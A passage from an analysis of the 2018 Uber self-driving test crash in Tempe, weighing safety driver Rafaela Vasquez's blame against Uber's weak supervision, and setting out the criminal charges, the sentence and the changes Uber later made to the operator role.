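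If the lawyers are right, the role was even worse than the NTSB's list of duties suggests, because Vasquez had a fifth duty, reading messages, that conflicted directly with watching the road. She would have risked a reprimand for neglecting it, even though Uber officially banned phone use. That would make her much less to blame, though perhaps not blameless, since a driver who must read messages can still look up more often than every 26 seconds.

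### How far was she to blame?

Even if Vasquez was watching television, there is an argument for leniency. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The car had taken her safely around the loop dozens of times, which taught her that looking away had no consequences. Nobody checked on her, and Uber had removed the colleague who would have noticed the phone. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, also attributed looking at a phone so often to complacency.

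Kratter and Morrison based a legal defence on this finding. To prove negligent homicide in Arizona, prosecutors must show a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers argued that if inattention is typical of people who monitor automation, it cannot be a gross deviation. They also objected that prosecutors had invited the grand jury to compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car.

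The lawyers chose the right comparison but concluded too much from it. Complacency can tempt a supervisor to look away and still leave them able to look back, just as the many drivers who speed on empty roads could slow down. The fact that a behaviour is typical excuses an involuntary lapse more than it excuses starting a TV programme before the car leaves the garage.

The details of the trip also count against her. In the same report, the NTSB calls her 26.5-second look "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". It came about 15 minutes after she reached the public road, too early to blame on a long shift. She had learned about the phone ban in training. She had also put a phone where she could see it, and philosophers trace blame to earlier choices like this one, where the person could foresee the danger and easily avoid it.

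Better evidence about other operators might change this judgement. Uber had cameras in their cars, but the NTSB does not report how much of the time these operators spent looking down. If fifty randomly chosen colleagues had also looked away for a third of each trip, it would be hard to call Vasquez unusually careless. The argument from complacency would be much weaker if they had looked away for only 3%.

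On the NTSB's account, Vasquez was seriously at fault, but less so than if she had done the same thing in a well-run test. She had fewer warnings and less support than a driver should have, and Uber's neglect had made her bad habit easier to keep. Uber was at fault whichever account of the phones is right, because it relied on one person to stay attentive at all times without checking that she did.

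### Who faced charges

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after her death, according to Kratter and Morrison. In March 2019, prosecutors said that the company was not criminally liable for the crash (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). In 2020, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide.

On 28 July 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. One of them told the judge that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left open whether the offence would finally count as a felony or a misdemeanour, and treated it as a misdemeanour for most purposes in the meantime.

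The sentence was fairly mild, and the county attorney said it reflected both mitigating and aggravating factors. The distribution of criminal liability is harder to defend. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its findings did not oblige anyone to prosecute Uber. Still, the only person convicted was the one with the least influence over how the tests were run. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this outcome well, as long as it isn't taken to mean that Vasquez was innocent.

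### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The table matches Uber's main changes to the supervisor's role with the six criteria.

| Change | Criterion |
|---|---|
| A second operator does the tagging, and the driver only watches the road and intervenes | Compatible duties |
| The cars travel at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 | Enough time |
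| Drivers work at the wheel for at most four hours per shift, with a break after two | Sustainable workload |
| A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and alerts a supervisor | Ability to detect errors |
| Training covers the abilities and limits of both Uber's and Volvo's systems | Authority and information |
| Any employee can report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop | Freedom to stop, escalate or refuse |

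At the lower speed of 25 mph, a driver who saw a pedestrian 74 metres ahead would have about 6.0 seconds to start braking instead of 2.6. The second operator removed a distraction and, by also watching the road, restored a safeguard.

The changes to working hours were less convincing, because two hours is still a long time to keep watch without a break. The camera could detect a driver looking at a phone but not one whose mind had wandered.

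Uber also made the car less dependent on its driver, as a stop-gap role requires. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on, and it removed the one-second pause. The new software allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks and kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation is not strong evidence, because Uber was under investigation, but the fixes address the faults investigators found.

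The NTSB describes better training and closer monitoring, but no test of how many of the software's failures drivers caught late in a shift. Uber could have run such a test without endangering anybody, by sending drivers onto its closed course after several hours of work and moving one of its motorised dummies into the car's path without warning.

Most of the remedies were available before Herzberg died. Uber already had cameras in its cars and had only recently stopped using second operators. Engineers resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking system within nine months of the crash. The NTSB said that the changes only began to address Uber's deficiencies. Uber expected to need until 2024 to set up a full safety management system, but in 2020 it announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora.
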